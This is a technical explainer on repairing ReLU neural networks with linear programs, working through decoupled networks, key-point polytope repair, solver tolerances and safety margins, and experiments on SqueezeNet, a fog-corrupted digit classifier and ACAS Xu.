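The output of a decoupled network on a fixed input is affine in the weights of any one value layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur use this fact to turn point repair into a linear program. Their algorithm takes an ordinary network, a choice of layer and a point specification. The specification pairs each listed input x with its own matrix A and vector b. The algorithm either returns a decoupled network that meets the specification or reports that no change to that layer can meet it.

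### From a specification to a linear program

The algorithm copies the network's weights into an activation channel and a value channel. For each listed input, it then computes the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row per output and one column per weight in the chosen value layer. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one weight.

In a ReLU network, the entry for the weight from unit p to unit q is the value that p passes on, multiplied by the effect on the output of adding 1 to the sum that q receives. The second factor is zero if q is off. For a bias, the first factor is 1.

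If Δ is the list of weight changes, the repaired output is N(x) + JΔ, so the requirement for this input is

A(N(x) + JΔ) ≤ b, or AJΔ ≤ b − A N(x).

Δ is the only unknown in these inequalities. The algorithm collects them for all the listed inputs and uses an LP solver to find the Δ that satisfies them with the smallest L1 or L-infinity norm. It then adds this Δ to the value layer and leaves the activation channel unchanged.

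Because the two channels start out identical, J is the same derivative that training software computes for the original network. Gradient descent follows this derivative in many small steps. One linear program can replace those steps in the decoupled network because its output is linear in the weights being changed.

The method also works for convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at many positions in an image. Each column of J is then the sum of one weight's effects at all those positions.

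The program has one unknown per weight in the layer and one inequality per row of A. An image with nine possible classes contributes eight inequalities, so 752 images contribute 6,016. For a layer with 50,000 weights, the table of coefficients would have about 300 million entries. The table is large, but its size grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the number of weights, and the solver has no on/off states left to decide.

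### The two-point example

The running example is N(x) = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃, with h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x) and h₃ = ReLU(x − 1). The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the value weights from x to h₁, h₂ and h₃, and let Δ₄ be the change to the bias of h₃, the only bias in the network.

| Input | Units on | N(x) | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Δ₃ | Δ₄ |
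|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | h₂ | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | h₂ and h₃ | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The last four columns are the Jacobians. The repaired outputs are therefore

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄,

and the specification becomes

0.6 ≤ Δ₂ ≤ 1

0.8 ≤ −1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 1.

This program is small enough to solve by hand. For the L1 norm, Δ₁ should be zero because it affects neither output. Δ₂ must be at least 0.6, and raising it further would only make the second requirement harder to meet. With Δ₂ = 0.6, the second requirement becomes 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≥ 1.7. A unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5 to the left side and a unit of Δ₄ adds only 1, so the smallest repair changes Δ₃ alone, by 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133. The total change is about 1.733.

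Minimizing the L-infinity norm instead spreads the change out. The optimum is Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = Δ₄ = 0.68, because 1.5 × 0.68 + 0.68 = 1.7. Both repairs give an output of −0.8 at input 0.5 and −0.2 at input 1.5.

Both repairs need the separate activation channel. If the L1 weights were used in an ordinary network, h₃ would receive 2.133 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.067 at x = 0.5 and turn on. The output there would be −0.733, above the permitted maximum of −0.8.

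### What "infeasible" proves

Suppose the engineer also wants N′(0.75) to stay at or above −1, as the original output of −0.75 does. Only h₂ is on at 0.75, so the new requirement is 0.75Δ₂ ≤ 0.25, while the requirement at 0.5 still includes −0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.3. Adding twice the first inequality to three times the second gives 0 ≤ −0.4, so no solution exists.

Every infeasible linear program has multipliers like these, which combine its inequalities into an obvious contradiction. Many solvers can output them, and anyone can check the proof with exact arithmetic.

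The proof covers only changes to the listed unknowns. If h₂ also had an adjustable bias, lowering its weight by 0.2 and raising its bias by 0.4 would meet both requirements. The proof also does not cover ordinary networks, which can move the borders between regions. With h₂ = ReLU(1.6x) and h₃ = ReLU(2.2x − 1.1), an ordinary network outputs −0.8, −0.65 and −0.2 at the three inputs, which meets all three requirements.

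A solver's result also depends on its floating-point arithmetic. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* describes a test problem that the solver handles in a fraction of a second. Multiplying the problem's columns by random factors between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁸ should make no difference in theory, but it made the solver return "infeasible or unbounded". The documentation recommends keeping coefficients within six orders of magnitude. The entries of a Jacobian can easily span a wider range, so a surprising "infeasible" is worth checking with the multipliers or after rescaling.

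### Why a repair needs a margin

A minimal repair changes the weights no more than the constraints require, so some outputs usually end up exactly on the boundary of what the specification allows, as both outputs do in the example. For a classifier without a margin, an output on this boundary is a tie between classes.

LP solvers work with rounded numbers and accept small constraint violations. By default, Gurobi treats a·x ≤ b as satisfied if a·x exceeds b by at most 10⁻⁶. It would therefore accept Δ₂ = 0.599999, which gives an output of −0.7999995 at 0.5, slightly above the limit. The tolerance is absolute, so it matters more when the scores are small. Gurobi can also return a solution whose violations exceed the tolerance, and then logs a warning.

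Newer algorithms for very large linear programs can be less precise. Gurobi 13.0 added the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which can run on a GPU. PDHG usually stops when the constraint violations are small relative to the right-hand sides of all the constraints taken together. According to Gurobi's *PDHG on GPU (alpha release)*, it may therefore violate individual constraints by much more than the solver's other LP methods do.

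Rounding the weights after the repair can introduce larger errors than the solver does. Rounding the example's L1 solution to two decimal places leaves h₂'s new weight at 1.6 but reduces h₃'s from 2.133 to 2.13. The output at 1.5 is then −0.205, which violates the specification.

The remedy is to tighten every constraint by a margin before solving. If rounding changes each weight by at most r, the left side of a constraint changes by at most r times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. At x = 1.5 that sum is 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4, so rounding to two decimals (r = 0.005) can shift the output by at most 0.02. Solving again with a margin of 0.02 gives weights of 1.64 and 2.187. After rounding the second to 2.19, the outputs are −0.82 and −0.175, both inside their ranges. The total weight change rises by about 5%, from 1.733 to 1.827.

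If the margin is too large, there may be no solution. Both ranges in the example are 0.2 wide, so no repair can achieve a margin above 0.1.

The calculation assumes that only the repaired layer is rounded. Rounding the whole network, as people often do to fit it on a small device, also changes the activation channel and can switch units on or off.

Output margins also do little to protect an input on the border between two linear regions. After the L1 repair, the example's output is −1.6 just below x = 1 and about −0.47 just above it. A rounding error in the activation channel could put x = 1 on either side of the border.

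Whatever the margin, the final check is to run the stored network on every listed input, using the software and hardware that will run it in practice. This takes little computation. If an output fails, the engineer can increase the margin and solve again. Hsu and colleagues also check their repairs on the actual network, but they do so because their constraints are only approximations.

### Repairing SqueezeNet

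Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest test used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters. They reduced its output to nine classes, and it correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary validation images from those classes. They took the images for the repair from a collection of natural adversarial examples, which are unedited photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong. SqueezeNet identified one photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

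The collection has 752 images in the nine classes, and the network classified 18.6% of them (about 140) correctly. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the network using sets of 100, 200, 400 and all 752 images. The sets included images that the network already classified correctly, so the linear program also had to keep those correct. They tried repairing each of ten layers separately and measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary validation images.

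For comparison, they fine-tuned all the layers together until the network classified every listed image correctly, once with batches of two images and once with batches of 16. In the table below, drawdown is in percentage points, and the repair time is for the layer with the lowest drawdown.

| Images | Layers repaired | Drawdown, best layer | Drawdown, worst layer | Repair time | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Fine-tuning time |
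|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 1 min 39 s | 8.2–10.2 | 5–9 min |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 2 min 51 s | 9.6 | 12–27 min |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 4 min 45 s | 11.1–13.8 | 34–69 min |
| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 8 min 28 s | 13.4–15.4 | 82–153 min |

With all 752 images, the solver found repairs for seven layers, proved that two others had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93.6% to 88.3%, while fine-tuning lowered it to about 80% or 78%. The worst repair also corrected every listed image but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 34.8%.

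An engineer doesn't know in advance which layer will be best, so the repair times in the table understate the work. Trying all ten layers one after another took 4 hours and 10 minutes for 752 images, longer than either fine-tuning run. Running them in parallel took 1 hour and 26 minutes. The fine-tuning times also leave out some work, since Sotoudeh and Thakur first had to search by hand for a learning rate. All the runs used ordinary processors. In the 400-image repairs, much of the time went into computing Jacobians because the software had no efficient routine for this.

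The 5.3-point drawdown is also a somewhat optimistic estimate, because Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best layer using the same 500 images on which they reported its drawdown. With so few images, chance can shift measured accuracy by one or two points, and choosing the layer with the lowest drawdown favours layers that benefited from chance. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap of at least eight points between the best repair and fine-tuning. Measuring the chosen layer's drawdown on a separate set of images would have avoided it.

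The reason the best repair did better is less clear. Sotoudeh and Thakur credit the guarantee that the weight change is minimal, but their repair also changed only one layer, while fine-tuning changed all of them. In a second comparison, they fine-tuned single layers with a penalty on large weight changes. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same or rose slightly, but the fine-tuning stopped early, and the networks never classified more than 28% of the listed images correctly. They did not test fine-tuning one well-chosen layer until all the listed images were classified correctly.

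The experiment didn't measure generalisation either. Sotoudeh and Thakur explain that the images share no feature that a repair could be expected to carry over to new ones. The 400-image repair left 352 images of the same kind unused, and the accuracy on those would have given some idea of whether the repair helped with images outside the 400.

### What a small weight change says about behaviour

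A minimal repair can still have high drawdown. All the SqueezeNet repairs were minimal for their layer, but their drawdown with 752 images ranged from 5.3 to 58.8 points.

For any input, listed or not, a weight change Δ changes the output of the decoupled network by exactly JΔ, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the layer's weights at that input. Each output changes by at most the L1 norm of Δ times the largest absolute entry in its row of J, and by at most the L-infinity norm of Δ times the sum of the absolute entries in that row. A small Δ therefore limits the change in output, but the limit is only useful if the entries of J are small. In a layer with thousands of weights, the sum of the absolute entries can be very large. This helps explain why Goldberger and colleagues lost ten points of accuracy when they relabeled one image by slightly changing nearly all of a layer's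 weights.

The running example has several repairs with the same outputs at the two listed inputs. All of them set Δ₂ to 0.6.

| What the repair minimises | Δ₃ | Δ₄ | Total weight change | Largest output change between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the weight changes | 1.133 | 0 | 1.733 | 1.067 |
| L-infinity norm of the weight changes | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| Largest output change between 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

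The repair with the largest total weight change changes the output least on this interval. It raises the output by 0.8 everywhere between 1 and 2, the smallest increase that meets the requirement at 1.5.

The size of a weight change also depends on how the network is written. Replacing h₂ = ReLU(x) with ReLU(10x) and its output weight −1 with −0.1 leaves the function the same. Correcting the output at x = 0.5 now requires changing the incoming weight by 6 instead of 0.6, even though both changes have the same effect on every input. For the same reason, comparing the sizes of minimal repairs in two layers is a poor way to predict which will do less harm.

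Minimising the weight change remains common, partly because it needs no data beyond the repair set. For example, a basic method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) minimises the L1 change to the final layer's weights and biases. When other data are available, the objective can also include the absolute change in output at those inputs. The output change is linear in Δ, so its absolute value can be encoded with the same kind of auxiliary variables as the L1 norm. Tao and colleagues minimise changes in both weights and outputs.

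Another option is to add inputs that the network already handles correctly to the specification as constraints. Hsu and colleagues require a set of examples to keep their labels, and set a separate margin for these and for the repaired examples. This protects the chosen examples directly, but every added constraint makes it more likely that no repair exists.

### Choosing a layer

In the 400-image SqueezeNet repairs, later layers had consistently low drawdown, while some earlier ones had very high drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore suggest concentrating on later layers when repairing networks of this kind. Repair speed is a poor basis for choosing a layer, because the layer that was fastest to repair had a drawdown of at least 31 points for every set size and the highest drawdown of any layer for the sets of 100 and 752.

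Their other experiments, which repaired whole regions of inputs, show that the last layer is not always best. In a three-layer digit classifier, repairing the second layer against fog lowered accuracy on clean digits by 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for the last layer. Repairing the last layer improved accuracy on other foggy digits slightly more, by 46.0 points compared with 42.9, and took 18 seconds instead of 11 minutes. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not try the first layer, because its 784 inputs would have created too many unknowns.

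The best layer to repair also depends on the method and the kind of fault. *DeepProv* (2025) repairs networks by acting on selected units, without a linear program. On the Ember network, repairing the first layer gave 77% accuracy under attack, while repairing other layers gave between 38% and 57%. The first-layer repair also gave the lowest accuracy on ordinary inputs, but accuracy there varied only from 90% to 94% across layers.

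A layer must also be flexible enough to meet the specification. The output layer has only one row of weights per class. In a two-class language model with 768 units per layer, that is 1,536 weights, while a fully connected layer before it has 589,824. Hsu and colleagues repair that earlier layer because changing the output layer may not be enough when the repair set is large. If the values that reach the output layer are linearly independent across the inputs in the repair set, some change to its weights can produce any desired scores. With 768 units, the values cannot be linearly independent for more than 768 inputs, so a repair may not exist.

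But a layer with more weights may still have no repair. On an ACAS Xu aircraft network, Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair only the output layer, although it has about a tenth as many weights as a typical hidden layer. For every other layer, the solver reported that no repair existed.

No rule reliably predicts which layer is best to repair, so the safest approach is to solve the linear program for every layer where it fits in memory and discard the layers that have no repair. The engineer can then compare drawdown and generalisation on one dataset, choose a layer, and measure the chosen network again on data not used in the choice.

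## Repairing every input in a region

Point repair gives no guarantee for inputs between the listed ones. A polytope specification covers every input in a region, but a linear program can hold only finitely many constraints. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore reduce the specification to a finite list of inputs, which they call key points. Changing the value weights of a decoupled network leaves its linear regions in place, so checking the key points is enough to determine whether a repair holds throughout the region.

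### From a region to its corners

The part of a linear region that lies inside the specified polytope is itself a convex polytope, so every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. The network is affine there, so its output at that point is the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners. Averaging preserves linear inequalities, so if the repaired network satisfies A N′(x) ≤ b at every corner, it satisfies the inequality on the whole piece.

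The same reasoning applies to an ordinary ReLU network once its weights are fixed. It doesn't help while a solver is still computing the weights, because changing them can move the corners. In a decoupled network, all the corners are known before the solver starts.

The algorithm cuts each polytope in the specification along the borders of the linear regions and passes the corners of every piece to the linear program for point repair. A solution makes the network correct at every point of the polytope with the smallest change to the chosen value layer. If there is no solution, no change to that layer can repair the network on the polytope. The method works only for piecewise-linear activation functions. Sotoudeh and Thakur first used this reduction in 2019, with the masking networks that preceded decoupled networks.

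For the running example N(x) = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃, suppose the specification is −0.8 ≤ N′(x) ≤ −0.4 for all x between 0.5 and 1.5. The border at x = 1 cuts this interval into two pieces, each with two endpoints. As before, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the changes to the value weights into h₂ and h₃, and Δ₄ is the change to the bias of h₃.

| Key point | Units on | Repaired output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | h₂ | −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ | −0.2 ≤ Δ₂ ≤ 0.6 |
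| 1, as part of [0.5, 1] | h₂ | −1 − Δ₂ | −0.6 ≤ Δ₂ ≤ −0.2 |
| 1, as part of [1, 1.5] | h₂ and h₃ | −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ | 0.2 ≤ −Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.6 |
| 1.5 | h₂ and h₃ | −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ | 0.2 ≤ −1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.6 |

The first two rows require Δ₂ = −0.2. This value also satisfies the other two rows when Δ₃ and Δ₄ are zero, so the smallest repair lowers the weight into h₂ from 1 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The output then falls from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1 and rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5. Two of these values lie exactly on the limits, so this layer has no repair with a safety margin unless h₂ also gets an adjustable bias.

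The input 1 appears twice because a repair can make a decoupled network's output jump at a border. Without the third row, the solver could return Δ₂ = −0.2, Δ₃ = 0.6 and Δ₄ = −0.9, which satisfy the other three rows. Inputs just above 1 would then give an output of about −1.1, below the permitted minimum of −0.8.

To constrain both sides, the program must compute the Jacobian at each corner with the activation pattern from inside the region it is checking. If it used the pattern at the corner itself, h₃ would count as off both times, because its input there is exactly zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the correct rule in an appendix, but their worked example uses the left-hand formula for both copies of the input 1. The mistake does not affect the smallest repair here.

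### Finding the regions on a line

The algorithm needs the linear regions inside each polytope. A network can have a huge number of regions, but a line or a plane through the input space crosses relatively few of them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes an exact method for finding the regions that a line segment crosses.

They illustrate it with a small loan-approval network whose inputs are a person's age a and income i, in thousands of dollars. Its two ReLUs receive

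u₁ = −1.7a + i + 3 and u₂ = 2a − 1.3i + 3.

The segment runs from a 20-year-old earning 30 to a 30-year-old earning 50. Along it, u₁ rises from −1 to 2 and u₂ falls from 4 to −2. Both change at a constant rate, so u₁ reaches zero a third of the way along and u₂ reaches zero two thirds of the way along. Sorting these crossing points and cutting the segment at each one gives three pieces, with borders at ages 23⅓ and 26⅔.

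For a deeper network, the procedure repeats layer by layer. The first layer is affine on each piece, so it maps the piece to another straight segment, which the second layer can cut in the same way. A network with l layers of d ReLUs each produces at most on the order of dˡ pieces, but usually far fewer in practice, because most ReLUs never switch along a given segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the computation often takes seconds even for networks with more than 60,000 units.

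An exact computation can reveal faults that sampling misses. On one line through the inputs of an ACAS Xu aircraft network, it revealed a stretch where the network's output was a strong left turn, with a weak left turn on either side. A plot based on evenly spaced samples did not show this stretch.

### Finding the regions on a plane

*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends the method to polygons, storing each one as a list of its corners in counter-clockwise order. For each ReLU in a layer, the tool checks the sum the unit receives at every corner. If some sums are positive and others negative, the unit switches inside the polygon, so the tool cuts the polygon in two. It continues until no unit in the layer switches inside any piece, then moves on to the next layer.

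For example, suppose a unit receives x₁ + x₂ − 1 on a square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2). The sums at those corners are −1, 1, 3 and 1. The sum is zero at (1, 0) on the bottom edge and at (0, 1) on the left edge. The line through these two points cuts the square into a triangle and a pentagon. Both shapes have the two points as corners, so the list has eight key points instead of the square's four.

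On eight two-dimensional slices of the ACAS Xu input space, SyReNN found between 30,769 and 38,965 linear regions and took 10 to 13 seconds per slice. Each slice varied the other aircraft's position and fixed its heading and both speeds.

SyReNN uses floating-point numbers, so it may place a corner slightly off its true position. The guarantee then has a small gap near the borders. When perfect precision is necessary, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using exact fractions to repeat the calculation or confirm the result.

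Storing corners in order works only in two dimensions, where each edge joins two neighbours in the list. In higher dimensions, the program must track faces, edges and corners, and how they fit together. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this and found the overhead too large.

### How the number of regions grows with dimension

Better bookkeeping would not remove the main obstacle, which is the number of regions. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along a flat surface: a point on a line, a line in a plane, a plane in three dimensions. If m such surfaces lie in general position, meaning that no unusual alignments occur, they divide n-dimensional space into

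C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m. When m is much larger than n, this is roughly mⁿ/n!.

For 300 units, as many as an ACAS Xu network has, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Inputs that vary | Linear regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 3 | 4.5 million |
| 4 | 335 million |
| 5 | 20 billion |

The real networks have six hidden layers. Depth can in principle produce many more regions, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that it typically doesn't. For random weights, they proved an upper bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume. The bound depends on the number of neurons, the input dimension, and constants that reflect how the weights and biases vary. In experiments with digit classifiers, the number of regions on a plane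 began near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. For 300 neurons that would be 45,000, not far above what SyReNN found on the ACAS Xu slices. On a line, the average number grows in proportion to the number of neurons (*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, 2019).

Full counts of the regions in small trained networks show the same growth. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, started from one region, solved a linear program for each unit to find the neighbouring regions, and repeated this until they had visited every region. Networks with four hidden layers of 16 units had about 624,000 regions on average with four inputs and 5.03 million with five. For two networks with 128 units, one with eight inputs and one with ten, they stopped after 8 million regions because a full count was infeasible. Stargalla,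 Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting the regions is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

The number of constraints grows even faster, because each corner belongs to more regions in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, a typical corner inside the polytope is a point where d units receive an input of exactly zero. Each of these units can be on or off near the corner, so the corner belongs to 2ᵈ regions and needs a separate set of constraints for each. That is two sets on a line, four on a plane and 32 in five dimensions.

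Even a polytope within a single linear region can have too many corners to list. Allowing every pixel of a 784-pixel image to vary within a small range gives a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. Linear programming duality can enforce an inequality throughout a piece without listing the piece's corners, but it adds some variables. The program would still need a set of constraints for every piece, so the number of regions would still limit the method.

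The relevant dimension is that of the polytope in the specification, which can be much lower than the number of network inputs. For example, a line between two images is one-dimensional however many pixels they have.

### Repairing a digit classifier against fog

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested polytope repair on lines with a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier was correct on 96.5% of clean test images but only 19.5% of foggy ones. The specifications consisted of 10, 25, 50 or 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to its foggy version.

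The 100 lines produced 16,024 key points. Every piece of a line contributes two endpoints, so the average line crossed about 80 linear regions. At each key point, the correct class must outscore nine others, which gives 144,216 inequalities.

The table below compares repairs of the second and last layers with fine-tuning of the whole network at two learning rates. Each cell gives the gain in accuracy on 10,000 foggy test images, followed by the drawdown on clean ones, both in percentage points.

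| Lines | Key points | Repair, second layer | Repair, last layer | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,730 | 30.7 / 1.3 | 32.1 / 5.7 | 27.5 / 8.3 | 4.2 / 56.0 |
| 25 | 4,314 | 35.5 / 1.8 | 38.3 / 5.5 | 51.0 / 3.8 | 22.4 / 36.5 |
| 50 | 8,354 | 38.3 / 2.6 | 44.5 / 5.9 | 55.8 / 4.7 | −8.2 / 85.2 |
| 100 | 16,024 | 42.9 / 2.4 | 46.0 / 5.9 | 60.0 / 3.2 | 37.7 / 31.4 |

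The solver found a repair in every case, so the repaired networks correctly label every point on the specified lines. With ten lines, repair also did better than fine-tuning on both measures. With 25 lines or more, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate generalised much better than repair. At 100 lines, it gained 60.0 points in 1.6 seconds, while the faster of the two repairs took 18 seconds.

With 100 lines and the lower learning rate, fine-tuning's advantage in generalisation is at least 14 points. Its drawdown of 3.2 points is only a little above the second layer's 2.4 and well below the last layer's 5.9. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the advantage slight and say that it comes with higher drawdown, but neither description fits these results.

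The results at the higher learning rate show the risk of fine-tuning. Drawdown was never below 31 points, and with 50 lines, fine-tuning ran for almost half an hour and left the network little better than random guessing. Repair with a linear program doesn't require choosing a learning rate. The solver took most of the repair time, accounting for 624 of the 656 seconds for the second layer with 100 lines. Finding the linear regions took one second.

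Because finding the linear regions is so fast, fine-tuning could also come with a guarantee on lines. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned on as many random points from the lines as there were key points, and the network usually learned to label all of them correctly, but this doesn't check the points in between. An engineer could check those by computing the fine-tuned network's own linear regions on the 100 lines and evaluating the network at their endpoints. If every endpoint has the correct label, the fine-tuned network is correct on all 100 lines, just as the repaired one is. If some fail, the engineer can add them to the training data and try again, although this isn't guaranteed to work. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not report such a check, so the experiment doesn't show how much of each line the fine-tuned networks got right.

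### Repairing slices of an ACAS Xu property

The second test of polytope repair used the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉ and property 8, which allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left". The property covers a five-dimensional region, too many dimensions for SyReNN, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of it that contained violations.

They removed the "or" by making the requirement stricter. At each key point, the repaired network had to select whichever permitted advisory the faulty network had scored higher.

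Choosing which permitted advisory to favour works at a single point, but on a linear region it is safe only if all the corners get the same choice. If the repair favours "clear of conflict" at one corner and "weak left" at another, a forbidden advisory that comes a close second at both can win halfway between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur state that any network meeting the stricter requirement also meets property 8, but they describe making the choice separately for each key point. The repaired network may therefore violate the property inside regions where the faulty network's preference changes from one corner to another. Cutting those regions along the line where the two scores are equal, and making one choice for each part, would prevent this.

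The ten slices gave more than 150,000 key points. The whole repair took 21.2 seconds, including 1.5 seconds for SyReNN and 7.0 for the solver. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the repaired network on 5,466 other inputs that violated property 8, taken from 12 more random slices, and on an equal number that the faulty network had handled correctly.

| | Repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Known violations still wrong (of 5,466) | 290 | 216 |
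| Correct inputs broken (of 5,466) | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21.2 seconds | stopped after 78 minutes |

The repair corrected 94.69% of the violations outside its specification and had no measured drawdown. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more but broke 12% of the inputs that had been correct, and it raised the number of errors on its own training points from 3 to 181. Those random points included only three faulty examples, so fine-tuning had very little information about the fault. Choosing points at the corners of the linear regions avoids this problem.

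The gentler, single-layer fine-tuning also tried on SqueezeNet did better. When applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 violations in under three seconds, with a drawdown below 1%. But it increased errors on the training points from 3 to between 10 and 50, so it did not repair the slices.

None of these results establishes property 8 for the whole region, and the 290 remaining errors indicate that the repaired network still violates it. The ten slices contain infinitely many inputs but have zero volume in the five-dimensional region, so the inputs in a real encounter would almost never lie exactly on one. The experiment measured how well the repair generalised beyond the slices, but the linear program did not guarantee correct behaviour there.

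### The speed comparison with exact search

Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair handled over 150,000 key points in under 30 seconds. They contrast this with the method of Goldberger and colleagues, which they say could repair only three points of the same network after running for a few days. The figures are correct, but the two programs performed different tasks.

Goldberger and colleagues alternated between repairing the listed inputs and verifying the property. When they stopped the program, it had completed its third repair and was checking whether property 8 held over the full five-dimensional region. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not attempt that check. The days of running time therefore reflect the difficulty of verification in 2020, not the time needed to solve for new weights.

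The comparison also provides little evidence about the benefit of decoupling. Both groups changed the output layer, the only one that Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair, and that layer needs no second channel. With the same key points and norm, they could have solved the same linear program, with 255 unknown weights and biases. The speed came from formulating the repair as a linear program and using SyReNN to find the corners. In this experiment, the decoupled network only helped rule out repairs to the other layers.

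After its output layer is repaired, the network is also still an ordinary ReLU network, so one of today's faster verifiers can check it over all five dimensions. An engineer could repair a set of slices, verify the whole property, then add a slice through each counterexample and repair again. Like Goldberger and colleagues' loop, this process might never end, but each round would correct a whole slice instead of a single point.

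## Repairs that keep an ordinary ReLU network

A decoupled repair meets its specification, but its output can jump at the border between two linear regions. After the smallest L1 repair of the two-point example, the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.467 at x = 1, where the original network is continuous and outputs −1.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that decoupling can introduce jumps in the network's output. ReLU networks with one output can compute every continuous piecewise-linear function and no others, so no ordinary ReLU network of any size can reproduce a jump. In a controller, a jump means a tiny change in a sensor reading can cause a large change in the command. Existing verifiers and deployment software also expect an ordinary network. Output-layer repairs avoid the problem because they don't need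 the second channel that decoupling adds.

### Copying the new weights back

Putting the repaired value weights into the original network and discarding the activation channel does not always work. In the two-point example, h₃ switches on at x = 0.5 and raises the output above the permitted maximum.

The linear program assumed that h₃ would stay off at 0.5, and nothing in it enforced that assumption. For an ordinary network, the program needs a constraint for every on/off state it relies on. These constraints are linear too. With Δ₂ and Δ₃ as the changes to the weights into h₂ and h₃, and Δ₄ as the change to the bias of h₃, the one that matters here is

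0.5(1 + Δ₃) − 1 + Δ₄ ≤ 0, or 0.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.5.

The constraint at 0.5 still requires Δ₂ ≥ 0.6, and the constraint at 1.5 becomes 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≥ 1.7. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives Δ₃ ≥ 1.2. The smallest repair is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1, which has an L1 norm of 1.9 instead of 1.733. The third unit becomes ReLU(2.2x − 1.1), and the outputs at the two inputs are −0.8 and −0.2, as required.

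This repair moves the border of the linear region from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Removing the jump while keeping the border at x = 1 would require a much larger total change of 7.4. The third unit would have to receive zero at x = 1, so Δ₄ = −Δ₃, and meeting the requirement at x = 1.5 would take Δ₃ = 3.4.

At 0.5 the third unit receives exactly zero, so a rounding error could turn it on. That does little harm in a continuous network: if the unit receives 0.001 instead of 0, the output changes by 0.001.

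### Holding the activation pattern

Tao and colleagues generalized this idea in a tool called APRNN. For each listed input, APRNN chooses an activation pattern, usually the one the network already has there, and adds a linear constraint for every ReLU that the repair can affect. Any solution is a set of weights for the original architecture.

The linear program may change the weights and biases of one layer and the biases of every later layer, but the later weights stay the same. Once the constraints fix the activation pattern, no unknown weight or bias multiplies another, so the outputs and the constraints on later units remain linear in the unknowns.

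The extra biases can make a repair much smaller. If the two-point example also has an adjustable output bias, the best repair lowers it by 0.3 and raises the weight into h₃ by 0.733, for a total change of 1.033. The third unit stays off at 0.5 anyway, so this is also the smallest decoupled repair with the same unknowns. However, changing an output bias shifts the output everywhere, including at negative inputs unrelated to the fault.

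APRNN minimises a combination of the largest change and the scaled sum of changes, counting changes to both the outputs and the weights. It runs in polynomial time, but only because it fixes the activation pattern in advance; ordinary single-layer repair is NP-hard. If the linear program has no solution with one pattern, it may still have one with another. In Tao and colleagues' example with the inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, no decoupled repair exists and APRNN fails with the original pattern, but it succeeds if the first input gets the pattern that the network has at 1.5.

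The same approach works for some activation functions that are not piecewise linear. Hardswish is zero below −3, equals its input above 3 and is curved in between. APRNN moves each unit's input out of the curved part, so a unit that receives −2 before the repair must receive −3 or less after it.

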